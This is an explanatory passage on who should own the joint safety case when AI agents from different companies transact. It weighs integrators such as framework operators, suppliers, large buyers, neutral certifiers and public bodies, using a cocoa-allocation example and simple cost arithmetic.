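Dividing the duties by ability helps because developers, manufacturers and marketplaces each know and control different things. A single owner that tried to do all the work would do much of it badly. The division is weakest where duties are shared. If two companies must test their agents together and neither does, each can say it was waiting for the other.

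The parties could solve this by naming one *integrator* to own the joint argument while everyone else keeps their own module. The integrator would check that each assumption has a guarantee to support it, and look for interactions the contracts don't cover. Every company would have to tell it about new versions, and it could suspend the agreement if the parts no longer fitted together. A developer would be responsible for any false test results it supplied, and the integrator would be responsible if nobody had checked whether the two agents counted rounds in the same way.

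If companies share a framework, its operator is the obvious owner of the safety case because it already sets the rules and can exclude members, as a stock exchange can. Otherwise, the companies have to find another owner.

In the cocoa case, the supplier could do it, because it knows how much cocoa it has and can announce that it will split the cocoa equally if the buyers have not agreed by five o'clock. If the manufacturers are competitors, a rule from the supplier may also raise fewer concerns about collusion than a private deal between them. The supplier might favour its larger customer, though, so both buyers should see the rule in advance.

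A large buyer could also take the role. A supermarket chain with hundreds of small suppliers can make its rules a condition of doing business. The suppliers would know clearly who is responsible, but the rules would probably protect the supermarket best.

A neutral company, such as a certifier or an insurer, would have less reason to favour one side. It could also run the software that enforces the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that anyone could host such software, because both sides can verify which program is running. But if a neutral company charges €50,000 a year and each deadlock costs the two manufacturers €10,000 in total, hiring it makes sense only if it prevents more than five deadlocks a year. If 1,000 companies used the same standard contract and split the fee, each would pay €50, but a mistake in the contract could affect all of them.

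For services that every agent needs, the integrator may have to be a public or non-profit body. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates for secure websites and became almost universal. They suggest that a standards body with government funding could do something similar for agents' identities, but none has taken on this role.

Two agents that meet once online, with no common host or contract, will probably have no integrator. Each owner has to assume the other side's promises are worthless, so its safety case can rely only on its own spending limits and backup plan, as in the café example. This limits the damage, but the owner will lose some deals that a reliable promise would have saved.
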